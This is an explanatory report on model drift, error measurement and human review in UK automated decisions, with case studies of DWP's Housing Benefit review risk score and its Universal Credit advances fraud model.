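# Automated decisions that went wrong in UK public services, finance and healthcare: the part played by model drift and missing checks

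## Automated decisions, model drift and human checks explained

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, with or without a human confirming it. In the UK, benefit offices use such software to choose which claims to investigate, lenders use it to accept or refuse applications, and hospitals use it to estimate a patient's risk or to read scans. In well-documented failures, parents have lost Child Benefit because travel records were incomplete, borrowers have received loans they could not afford, and software has put patients in the wrong risk group.

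Model drift is a loss of accuracy after deployment, caused by a change in the data, the population or the relation between inputs and outcomes. Several of the systems in this report contained no machine learning, and some of the faults were present from the first day, so people blame "AI" and model drift for such failures too often.

### Rules, models and what the software is for

A fixed rule is a condition that someone sets in advance and software applies to every case, such as sending a letter if a form is 30 days late or paying nothing if savings exceed a set sum. A conventional statistical model is a formula whose weights analysts estimated from past records. It might add up points for age, income and missed payments, and turn the total into a probability of default. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) defined machine learning as using computational techniques to build statistical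 models, often complex ones, typically from a lot of data, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*. The ICO was the UK's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when a new Information Commission took over its functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

Conventional statistics and machine learning overlap, and a simple regression can count as either. In *About this guidance*, the ICO accepts that organisations may use statistical models to make predictions about people without calling this machine learning or AI, and advises them that much of its AI guidance is relevant anyway. The distinction between rules and models matters more in practice, because an outsider can check a rule by reading it, whereas a model has to be checked against what actually happened to people.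 The testing framework in *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the government's digital office, CDDO, therefore calls for different tests for rule-based systems, predictive models and generative chatbots.

Data protection law defines an automated "decision" more narrowly than ordinary usage does. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it will take. The system that then rejects a card is applying a human decision, so it does not make a "decision" in the legal sense. A lettings platform that weighs someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, and then blocks the lease, does make one because it is making its own judgement. The ordinary meaning has to cover both systems, because a rule that wrongly stops a payment does as much harm as a model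 that wrongly stops one.

What an organisation lets software do matters at least as much as how the software works. Some systems decide the outcome themselves, refusing a loan or stopping a payment without a human checking first. Others select cases for a human to review. The ICO describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee's repeated lateness to a manager, who reviews the record and decides whether to issue a warning. Lawyers call a decision "solely automated" only when no human has any meaningful part in it.

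A flagged claimant may wait weeks for money or have to find old documents, even if an official eventually clears the claim. Officials review only the cases that the software flags, so they can correct a wrong flag but cannot catch a case that the software missed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, may also keep them from correcting many wrong flags. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical tool that listens for early signs of Alzheimer's disease and was trained on native English speakers from one region. When used nationally, it flags healthy people with other accents, and some doctors accept its results even when standard memory tests contradict them. The review sets out the consensus of an expert group convened by the Medicines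 and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medical devices.

### Measuring errors

Most models produce a score. The organisation picks a threshold, and flags, refuses or recalls every case that scores above it. Some of those cases will be false positives (honest claims flagged as fraud, healthy women called back). Some cases below the threshold will be false negatives, which the system should have caught.

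A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of error a system makes. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) points out that if 90% of the emails in an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but useless. Analysts therefore use two separate measures: sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity, the share of all other cases that it leaves unflagged. (Machine-learning texts call sensitivity "recall", but in breast screening the recall rate is the share of women called back for further tests.) Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a fraud-detection system catches more fraud but also flags more honest people.

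Neither measure answers the question that a flagged person would ask, which is how often a flag is right. That is precision, also called the hit rate or positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which fraud, cancer or default is really present:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all cases that are both true and flagged. The bottom line adds the false alarms.

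A hypothetical model checks 10,000 benefit claims for overpayments, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 2,000 | 600 |
| Overpaid claims that the model flags | 1,600 | 480 |
| Correct claims that the model flags | 800 | 940 |
| All flagged claims | 2,400 | 1,420 |
| Precision | 67% | 34% |

The model is unchanged. It still catches the same share of overpaid claims and clears the same share of correct ones, but two-thirds of its flags are now wrong, up from one-third, because the base rate (the share of claims that are overpaid) has fallen. The base rate can fall this far because overpayment has become rarer, or because an office tried the model on a group of high-risk claims and then applied it to everybody.

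Precision should be compared with the base rate before anyone calls a model bad. In the example, the flags are right 3.3 times as often as random picks when the base rate is 20%, and 5.6 times as often when it is 6%. The model has, if anything, become more useful for directing scarce investigators, but the people it flags are now much more likely to have been flagged wrongly.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a thousand patients a 10% risk of a heart attack, about a hundred of them should have one. A model can rank people perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles everyone's estimated risk. This does no harm if a hospital only uses the model to see the highest-risk patients first, but it does a good deal of harm if the hospital treats everyone whose estimated risk is above a fixed percentage.

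### What drift is

Write x for the inputs to a model (income, age, the pixels of a scan) and y for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift, the general statistical term, as any change in this joint distribution between an old and a new set of data. The distribution splits into two factors:

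P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

Here P(x) is the mix of cases coming in, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome for a case with given inputs.

Data shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(x), the distribution of a model's inputs. In a retrospective evaluation that Rotalinti and colleagues cite, a software update to mammography equipment altered the images, and the recall rate of an unchanged AI system tripled. A shift can do harm by bringing in more cases of a kind that was rare in the training data, where the model's estimates are poor. It can also do harm when the estimates stay accurate but more people score above the threshold. Rotalinti and colleagues note that the number of patients who get a treatment can then change even though the model is the same and ranks patients as well as before.

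Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), which means that the same inputs come to predict a different outcome. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or loan policy as the usual example in lending. Its example of data shift is a slow rise in wages, which undermines a score based on income. The rise changes only the mix of applicants if a £30,000 salary still implies the same chance of repayment. But if £30,000 buys less than it did, the same salary now predicts a different outcome, and the lender has concept drift as well.

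A changed base rate is a third way to describe a change in the same joint distribution. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out that P(x) P(y|x) can equally be written as P(y) P(x|y), where P(y) is the base rate and P(x|y) describes what true cases and other cases look like. In the benefits example, only P(y) changed in the second version, but both P(x) and P(y|x) changed in the first. The share of claims flagged fell from 24% to 14%, and the chance that a flagged claim was overpaid fell from 67% to 34%. Whether this is called data shift or concept drift is therefore a matter of notation.

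The choice of description does affect the repair. When only the base rate has changed and the new one is known, Bayes' theorem can correct the old probabilities without retraining. The odds that a flagged claim was overpaid used to be 2 to 1. Multiplying them by the new base-rate odds (6/94) and dividing by the old (20/80) gives about 0.51 to 1, or the 34% in the table. *Shift Happens* contrasts this with concept shift, which is generally hard to adjust for because the relation between x and y has changed in an unknown way.

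Official sources use the terms for drift more loosely. The ICO writes "concept / model drift" as if the two were the same. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes data drift as a change in the underlying data and concept drift as a change in the data's statistical properties, which barely distinguishes the two.

### Failures that are not drift

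Many failures involve no drift. A process change is a change in how people run a system, such as removing a check, widening a time window or moving a threshold. The results change even though the model is the same. A design defect is a fault present from the first day of use, such as a wrongly coded variable or an assumption that never held.

Running old cases through the system again is one way to tell these causes apart. If it gets the old cases wrong, the fault is probably a design defect. If it handles the old cases well but the new ones badly, the world or the data has probably drifted. If the scores are as good as ever but people are still being harmed, the cause is probably how the organisation uses the scores. The distinction matters because retraining on fresh data can correct drift but will not restore a check that a manager removed.

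Rotalinti and colleagues classify these changes differently, counting a changed threshold as a form of concept drift. This is reasonable for a medical device regulator, since a new threshold can affect patients as much as a new disease pattern would. But when a manufacturer moves a threshold, nothing about the patients or the disease has changed, and the word "drift" makes it hard to see that somebody chose to move it.

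Several causes of drift can also occur together. Rotalinti and colleagues discuss a sepsis model whose warnings lead doctors to treat patients earlier, which changes the patients' measurements, the tests that doctors order and the link between those measurements and the outcome. The researchers regard working out how much each cause contributes to a model's decline as an open problem.

### Feedback, and why drift goes unseen

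A model's output shapes the data that later models learn from. If a benefit office investigates only the claims its model flags, it does not find out which of the others are fraudulent, and its next training set contains only the kinds of case the old model picked out. A new type of fraud that scores low is not investigated or recorded, so later models also score it low.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome for some cases, and explains why standard corrections for skewed samples often fail. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and credit.

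A benefit office lacks outcomes for the claims it did not flag, and a lender lacks them for the applicants it refused, because they had no loan to repay. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a worse version of this problem in fraud detection, where a firm never verifies the transactions its model classed as fraud, yet commonly uses them as confirmed examples to train the next model. The new model therefore learns partly from the earlier model's guesses. The paper reports that unfairness between groups of customers grew in an experiment where models were retrained each month on such data.

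Outcomes also arrive late. If a model predicts diabetes within five years, nobody can fully check this month's predictions until five years have passed, and the population can change considerably in that time. If doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

### Monitoring

Organisations have a few basic ways of watching for drift, and the quick ones say least about whether decisions are right.

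Comparing the distribution of a model's inputs with that of its training data does not require outcomes, so it can give a warning within days. Rotalinti and colleagues list the usual measures, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. However, harmless changes can also trigger a warning, and the comparison can miss concept drift, which can happen without any change in the inputs.

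The flag rate is even easier to monitor, because any office can count how many cases its system flags each week. A sudden jump or fall is a good reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause. Suppose the office in the example knows only that its flag rate has dropped from 24% to 14%. At least two explanations could fit. Fewer claims of the risky kind may be coming in, with flags still right 67% of the time, in which case the base rate would be about 14%. Or the base rate may have fallen to 6%, with flags right 34% of the time. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, no analysis of the data alone can distinguish a shift in inputs from a shift in the base rate.

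Checking a random sample of flagged claims can show whether precision has fallen. Among 200 such claims, investigators would find about 133 overpaid ones if precision were still 67%, and about 68 if it had dropped to 34%. Measuring what the system misses takes far more checks. At the 6% base rate, only 120 of the 8,580 unflagged claims are overpaid, so a random 200 of them would include about three. This may be one reason an office would rather send its investigators to the flagged claims, but it cannot know the system's sensitivity without randomly checking some unflagged ones.

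The sample can favour some cases over others. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) shows that audits aimed at priority cases create feedback bias even before any drift, and corrects for it by weighting each audited case by the inverse of its known chance of selection. If an office checks every flagged claim and one in 50 unflagged claims, each unflagged claim checked counts 50 times. This works only if the office records those chances and every case has some chance of being selected. The paper also spreads a limited audit budget over time, reserving some of it for periodic audits and adding a short burst of checks after a surprising result.

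Tracking calibration over time means comparing predicted and observed frequencies for each month's cases as their outcomes come in. This is the most direct test of a risk score, but also the slowest, because the outcomes must be known first.

UK guidance calls for this kind of monitoring. The ICO expects organisations to monitor more often where errors would do people more harm, and to decide and document in advance what level of performance should trigger retraining. Its guidance is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The UK government's *AI Playbook Posters* tell public bodies to put testing in place for drift and bias. But most monitoring is meant to detect change, so an organisation can monitor a system closely and never notice a design defect that has been part of the baseline since launch.

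### How common automated decisions are

Few UK businesses report making automated decisions. According to the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 1% of businesses that handle digitised personal data reported doing so in 2024, and 10% of large ones. Automated decisions are much more common in finance, where 55% of AI applications involve some automated decision-making. Government departments and their agencies must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The register of these tools had more than 100 entries by November 2025, including tools for welfare fraud, Universal Credit risk scoring, child maintenance and tax investigations. The total includes tools that only advise as well as those that decide.

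The ICO attributes the low business figure partly to how automated decision-making is defined. The legal definition covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so many organisations class their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" and are not counted.

The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), a newer edition of the survey behind those figures, gives 5% overall and 8% for large businesses. These are not comparable with the earlier numbers because interviewers now ask the question only of businesses that already used AI. Since 41% of businesses with digitised data used AI, the 5% amounts to roughly 2% of all businesses with such data. This estimate leaves out firms that make decisions using fixed rules and do not think of themselves as using AI.

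Self-reports are unreliable in any case. Interviewers for the ICO's *Data Controller Study 2025* (2025) went back to 20 organisations and found that they had a poor understanding of these technologies and had often reported uses that did not fit the definitions or did not involve personal data. Those errors would inflate the count, but evidence from recruitment points to undercounting. On 31 March 2026, the ICO published findings from its work with more than 30 employers. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that one finding was frequent reliance on recruitment tools without effective human oversight. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that many of these employers were probably making solely automated decisions with fewer safeguards than the law requires for such decisions.

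## Housing Benefit reviews: a risk score that did worse than its pilot

Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent, and councils run it under rules set by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). From 2020 to 2025, DWP paid councils to review the claims that its risk model scored highest. Reviews changed the award in about two-thirds of high-risk cases in a 2019 pilot, but in only about one-third over three years of live use. The model uses conventional statistics and only selects claims for council staff to check. It is not known whether the model drifted.

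### How the scheme worked

DWP calls the scheme the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative. According to the launch circular, DWP's *A5/2020* (2020), the model uses the size of the award, the type of claim and tenancy, the claimant's age, gender, savings and disregarded income, and who else lives in the home. Logistic equations estimate the chance that an award will end or fall, and linear equations estimate the size of any fall. Each month DWP sent councils a ranked list of their claims. It marked those among the 400,000 highest scores in the country, so the threshold was set by rank rather than by a fixed level of risk.

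DWP's *A4/2023* (2023) told councils that a high score means a change of circumstances is likely, not an overpayment. Someone whose income changes often can score high even if they report every change on time. DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of answers to councils' questions, explains that claims for supported accommodation, where tenants get care or supervision with their housing, score high because they are two to three times more likely to end and the awards are large. Councils objected that they often hear about these changes anyway, and DWP let them skip such claims. The model also took no account of recent reviews, so a claim could stay near the top of the list after a council had found it correct.

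Council staff carry out the reviews. They check the evidence on file, ask the claimant for more and recalculate the award if something has changed. Haringey Council's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* asks for details of the claimant's household, earnings, benefits, savings, property and rent. The score does not itself stop anyone's payments, but a claimant who fails to respond to the review can lose them. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* warns that the council will suspend a claim if the claimant does not complete the review within a month, and Swindon Borough Council's *Housing Benefit* also mentions cancellation.

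### The pilot and the live results

In the pilot, sixteen councils reviewed claims that the model had rated high or medium risk. They changed 64% of the high-risk awards and 22% of the medium-risk ones. DWP concluded that the model was a good predictor and funded reviews across the country.

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained the results of the first three live years under freedom of information law, and The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported them. DWP had already given councils the figures for the first two years, which appear in the table, and the third-year figure comes from The Guardian.

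| High-risk claims | Reviews completed | Overpaid | Underpaid | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2019 | not given | not given | not given | 64% |
| October 2020 to March 2021 | 88,800 | 26% | 9% | 34% |
| 2021–22 | 177,000 | 28% | 9% | 37% |
| 2022–23 | not given | not given | not given | 37% |

The Guardian reports the figures for the first two years in reverse order, with 37% followed by 34%. Either way, about one award in three was wrong. These rates include honest mistakes and underpayments as well as fraud. In the first two years, reviews found underpayments in roughly 24,000 cases.

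The Guardian reported that more than 200,000 people with correct claims were reviewed, at a cost of about £4.4 million. That would pay for about 205,000 reviews at DWP's standard rate of £21.43 each. (DWP has also reported saving £4.4 million with its machine-learning model for Universal Credit advances, but that figure is unrelated.) The total may be too low. DWP's own figures imply about 170,000 reviews without a change in the first two years, which leaves only about 35,000 for the third, even though councils had to take part by then.

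DWP told the newspaper that it could not comment before the general election. Its circular to councils *A5/2022* (2022) reported that the scheme had "delivered as intended" overall in its first year, despite variation between councils, and a later circular, *A5/2024* (2024), still described the model as a good predictor. Big Brother Watch called the algorithm "underperforming" and the checks on correct claims pointless.

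### Possible explanations

The pilot may have been unrepresentative. It involved 16 councils, compared with 267 in the first live year, and DWP's launch circular does not explain how DWP chose the 16 or how many claims they reviewed. The pilot's "high risk" group may also have been narrower than the top 400,000 claims were later. If a third of the live cases had resembled the pilot's high-risk claims and two-thirds its medium-risk claims, reviews would have changed 36% of them, almost exactly the actual share. However, councils completed only 177,000 reviews in 2021–22, and DWP had asked them to start with the highest scores, so they should not have had to go that far down the list.

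The reviews may have become less thorough. At launch, DWP defined a full review as one in which the claimant supplied all their details and evidence again. By the end of 2021, DWP was asking councils to consider the evidence they already held, along with any newer information they could find. A lighter review would probably find fewer errors even if nothing was wrong with the model.

Another possibility is that earlier reviews had already corrected many errors, leaving fewer to find. This seems to have happened with self-employed claimants. During a review of 72,000 cases in 2018–19, the share of working-age self-employed claimants whose recorded earnings had not changed for a year fell from 52% to 21%, according to DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 11/2019 Appendix A* (2019). According to the launch circular, 75% of those reviews changed the award. After self-employed reviews became part of the new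 scheme, 18% changed the award in the first year and 12% in the second. Fixed data-matching rules, not the risk score, selected those claims, so the rate could fall steeply without any fault in a statistical model. The comparison is rough because DWP had also added new matching rules.

Earlier corrections explain less about the claims that the risk score selected. The hit rate had already fallen to about a third in the first six months of live use, when most of the 267 participating councils were reviewing claims under the scheme for the first time. It then stayed roughly level for three years, although it should have kept falling if each round of reviews left fewer errors to find.

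The move to Universal Credit could have lowered the base rate too. Housing Benefit was closing to new working-age claimants, and some changes of circumstances move an existing claimant onto Universal Credit. Claimants whose circumstances changed most would tend to leave, and reviews of those who remained would find fewer changes. That would be real drift, though normally gradual, and DWP's circulars contain no figures to test this with.

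The scheme's launch coincided with Covid. DWP paused it in spring 2020 and restarted it that October, letting councils opt out for the first two years. The pandemic made some kinds of review, such as home visits, difficult. It also changed people's work and incomes, so the characteristics that had predicted a change in 2019 may no longer have done so, which would be concept drift. But the hit rate was no higher in 2022–23, after the restrictions had ended, so Covid is unlikely to be the main cause.

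Differences between councils affected the figures. DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 1/2021* (January 2021) reported that some councils had changed an award without recording the review as the reason, and that others had entered cancelled reviews as completed ones with an unknown outcome. Both errors could make the hit rate look too low. DWP also allowed councils to count a review as successful if the claimant did not send the information requested and the council ended the claim, which could make the hit rate look too high. Some of the awards recorded as wrong may therefore have belonged to people who were entitled to the money but did not reply.

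An unrepresentative pilot or a change in how councils did the reviews seems more likely to me than gradual drift, because the hit rate dropped at once and then stayed level. But DWP's circulars contain only national totals, which are not enough to tell which explanation is right. DWP could compare the 16 pilot councils' live results with their own pilot results, which would remove most of the effect of differences between councils. Reviewing a random sample of claims each year would show whether the base rate had fallen. Hit rates for each band of scores, with first reviews kept separate from repeat ones, would show whether the model still ranked claims well.

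*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's automated tools for detecting fraud and error, and found that the department had fully answered only seven.

DWP did monitor the scheme, but its main indicator assessed councils on the assumption that the model was accurate. The indicator divides the value of the reductions a council makes by the value the model predicts. DWP told councils that a low score suggested they needed to find more changes or persuade claimants to report more. But a council would also get a low score if the model's prediction was too high.

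### Whether one in three beats random selection

A hit rate of one in three can still be much better than picking claims at random. It has to be compared with the base rate, which here is the share of all Housing Benefit claims that a full review would change, and DWP has not published that figure. DWP estimated in 2020 that inaccuracy cost £1.3 billion, about 6% of the £20.8 billion spent on the benefit, but that is a share of spending, not of claims.

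The pilot's medium-risk claims are the nearest thing to a comparison group. In the pilot, high-risk awards were 2.9 times as likely to change as medium-risk ones. If the medium-risk rate later fell from 22% to about 13%, the model was still ranking claims as well as it had in the pilot, and there were fewer errors to find. If the rate stayed at 22%, high-risk awards had become only 1.7 times as likely to change. DWP could have found out which happened by having councils keep reviewing some medium-risk claims after the launch.

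In the score's favour, its hit rate was about twice that of DWP's data-matching referrals, where reviews changed 16% of awards in both years. The Guardian also reported that full reviews saved £2.71 for every pound spent in 2021–22, or about £58 per review at the standard rate. So the reviews were probably worth the money to the taxpayer, even though most changed nothing. These figures do not show how much of the saving came from the score, since reviewing randomly chosen claims might have saved money too.

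### Harm to people whose awards were correct

Most people whose awards were correct presumably lost some time and worried, but lost no money. The Guardian noted that the Information Commissioner looked at algorithms and similar systems in 11 councils in 2023 and found no evidence that they caused claimants harm or financial loss. That inquiry covered a small sample of councils and was not specifically about this score. Big Brother Watch had little evidence of its own at first. In *Research*, its post on a forum for welfare advisers, an investigator described the effect of the reviews on claimants as a missing piece of the puzzle and asked for examples.

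People are most likely to lose money when they are entitled to the benefit but cannot produce the paperwork. Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination* describes a Wandsworth woman whose council asked for proof of income and more than a year of Universal Credit calculations. When she did not provide them, the council ended her award, and she built up more than £20,000 in rent arrears. After her lawyers prepared a legal challenge, the council conceded that its decision was unlawful and awarded her over £19,000 in backdated benefit, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit*.

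Her barrister suspected that the risk score had prompted the review, but this has not been confirmed. If so, DWP's rules would have allowed the council to record the end of her claim as a success. A hit rate calculated this way can hide the most serious harm a review causes.

I would count reviews of correct claims as a burden on claimants even when no payment stops. A check that takes a council officer less than an hour may take much longer for a claimant who has to find old bank statements, and the £4.4 million does not include the claimant's time. But this burden has to be weighed against the help reviews give to people who were underpaid, and the debts they can limit by catching overpayments that would otherwise go unnoticed for years.

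### The scheme in 2025 and 2026

The score no longer determines who gets a review. By 2024–25 many working-age claimants were moving to Universal Credit, and DWP told councils they could go further down the list to find claims they had time to finish reviewing.

In April 2025 the department dropped the top 400,000. DWP's *A7/2025 Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2025) asks councils to review every standard pension-age claim except those from people who receive only Savings Credit, a pension top-up. This meant 368,104 reviews, with about £9.7 million in funding. Councils still receive a score for every claim but do not have to follow it. DWP attributes the new approach to the change in the caseload and does not mention the hit rate.

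The same approach continues in 2026–27, with about £10.3 million of funding. DWP's *A2/2026* (2026) raises the payment to £30.13 per review. This includes £2.68 for keeping public information up to date and notifying claimants of the result, even when nothing has changed. In June 2026 DWP added a circular called "Closure of Working Age Housing Benefit" to its *Housing Benefit adjudication circulars 2026* (2026).

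Reviewing everyone in a group puts more people with correct awards through a check. It also produces the evidence that was missing before, at least for pensioners. Councils now review low-scoring claims as well as high-scoring ones, so DWP could work out the base rate and test how well the score predicts changes. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 circular includes such results.

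## Universal Credit advances: a fraud model with uneven referrals

People who claim Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for some of the money early. A machine-learning model at DWP scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to staff. In 2024–25 the model was almost three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. It also referred some groups far more often than others, and its referrals of older claimants were more often wrong. DWP had already found disparities by age and nationality in February 2024. It has not published enough to show whether the cause is a design defect or drift.

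### Why advances attract fraud

New Universal Credit claimants wait five weeks for their first payment. During the wait, they can borrow up to the estimated amount of that payment as an advance, which they repay from later payments. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) calls the wait a major driver of debt and food bank use and reports that nearly a third of Universal Credit households are repaying an advance. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

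An advance is only useful if it arrives quickly, which leaves little time to check the applicant's claims. In 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO) reported about 100,000 fraudulent advances in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official. DWP responded with several new controls, including the fraud model. Until it had the model, DWP required every claimant to attend an appointment to verify their circumstances before it paid an advance.

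### How the model works

DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a supervised binary classifier, which learns from past requests for advances and their outcomes how to sort new requests into two classes. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the training data consisted of historical claimant data and fraud referrals.

When someone asks for an advance, the model uses details from their claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is above a threshold, payment pauses and a caseworker reviews the request. The claimant may have to provide more evidence. The caseworker then approves or refuses the advance, and DWP adds the result to the data it uses to retrain the model.

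Caseworkers do not see the score, and DWP does not tell them the model made the referral. DWP also sends them some randomly chosen low-risk requests, so they cannot assume every case is suspicious. A claimant who is refused an advance can appeal or ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

DWP maintains that the model makes no automated decisions because a human decides every case it refers. That is true of refusals, but the department compares referred claimants' waiting times with those of people whose requests it "approved automatically", so software does decide when no fraud control flags a request. Payment is also paused before a caseworker has looked at a referred request.

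DWP withheld 17 fields of the record, including the type of algorithm, the training data and the number of requests scored, saying disclosure could help criminals. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year.

### How much fraud it finds

DWP began using the model in May 2022 and found it about three times as effective as a random control group, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). DWP's fairness assessment for 2024–25, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives the ratio as 2.9. Analysts calculated this by comparing the share of the model's referrals that caseworkers refused with the share they refused in a random sample.

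DWP says this sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, that half would have the model's own hit rate, so the ratio could hardly exceed 2. Presumably DWP sampled the same percentage of each group, which would make the sample representative. The 2.9 would then be the model's hit rate divided by the base rate, which is the comparison missing from the Housing Benefit scheme.

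DWP does not publish the hit rate, but its fraud estimates give a rough idea of it. DWP estimates that fraud and error took between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion, or at most 7.5%. If the base rate was no higher than that, the hit rate was no higher than about 22%, and caseworkers approved about 78% or more of the requests the model sent them. The hit rate could be higher, because the estimate measures money lost after DWP's controls had stopped some fraud.

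The direct savings are small. The National Audit Office reports that DWP estimates them at £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025. Schofield puts the number of refused requests at around 7,000, which works out to about £630 per refusal. DWP cannot separate the cost of the model from its other spending on data analytics, so nobody can say whether the savings exceed the cost.

DWP also says the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half. It estimated this fraud at £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and both use a wider definition of fraud than the NAO's 2020 figure. The model may deter fraudsters who expect to be caught, and the £4.4 million would not fully include the savings from this. However, Schofield attributes the larger, indirect savings to DWP's controls as a whole.

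Schofield also told MPs that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of requests are fraudulent. DWP should be able to estimate that share at least roughly from the control sample, and publishing the estimate would make the "three times" figure much easier to interpret.

### The hit-rate test

DWP first analysed the model's fairness in February 2024. Its annual report stated that the results raised no "immediate concerns", but DWP did not release them, which Public Law Project, a legal charity, criticised in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity later obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and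 nationality. Statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and in a large dataset even a trivial difference can be significant.

The assessment DWP published in July 2025 measures the disparities by how often the model refers people from a group and how often caseworkers refuse the requests it refers (the hit rate). An invented example shows why both measures are needed.

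| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Referrals | 50 | 100 |
| Refusals after referral | 25 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 30% |
| Legitimate requests delayed | 25 | 70 |

The model refers twice as many people from group B, but the 50 extra referrals lead to only five extra refusals, and 45 more people with legitimate requests have to wait. The extra referrals could be reasonable if group B contained twice as much fraud, but a referral should then be about as likely to be right in either group. Referrals from group B are right less often, which suggests that the model overestimates the risk there and that DWP could refer fewer people from that group without missing much fraud.

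The next table gives the actual results for 2024–25 as ratios to a comparison group. A ratio of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely as in the comparison group. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the ratio for refusals per request scored.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Hit rate | Refusals per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
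| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

All the differences in the referral and hit-rate columns are statistically significant except the one in hit rate for non-UK nationals. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

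The results for claimants aged 55 to 65 were much like those for group B. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be right. DWP accepted that for some age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". The ratio of 49 for people aged 66 and over is less informative than it looks, because they made up only 0.1% of the data. Pensioners can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits, so the model may have had very few genuine requests from people of that age to learn from.

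DWP's reading of the other results is questionable. DWP treats a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. It therefore approved the results for couples and for people who reported an illness, since the model both referred these groups less often and was right about them less often. But the hit rate for couples was a quarter of the rate for single claimants, which is a poor result. If the rate for single claimants were 22%, it would be about 5% for couples, and caseworkers would approve 19 of every 20 couples' requests that the model referred. The model refers couples only slightly less often than single people, but the hit rate suggests it should refer them much less often.

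The same reasoning counts against a good model. If one group had twice as much fraud as another, a good model would refer it about twice as often, with equal hit rates. The result for non-UK nationals is close to this, yet DWP classed it as inconsistent and promised to act on it. DWP uses the hit rate as evidence of how common fraud is within a group, but the hit rate also depends on how selectively the model refers people.

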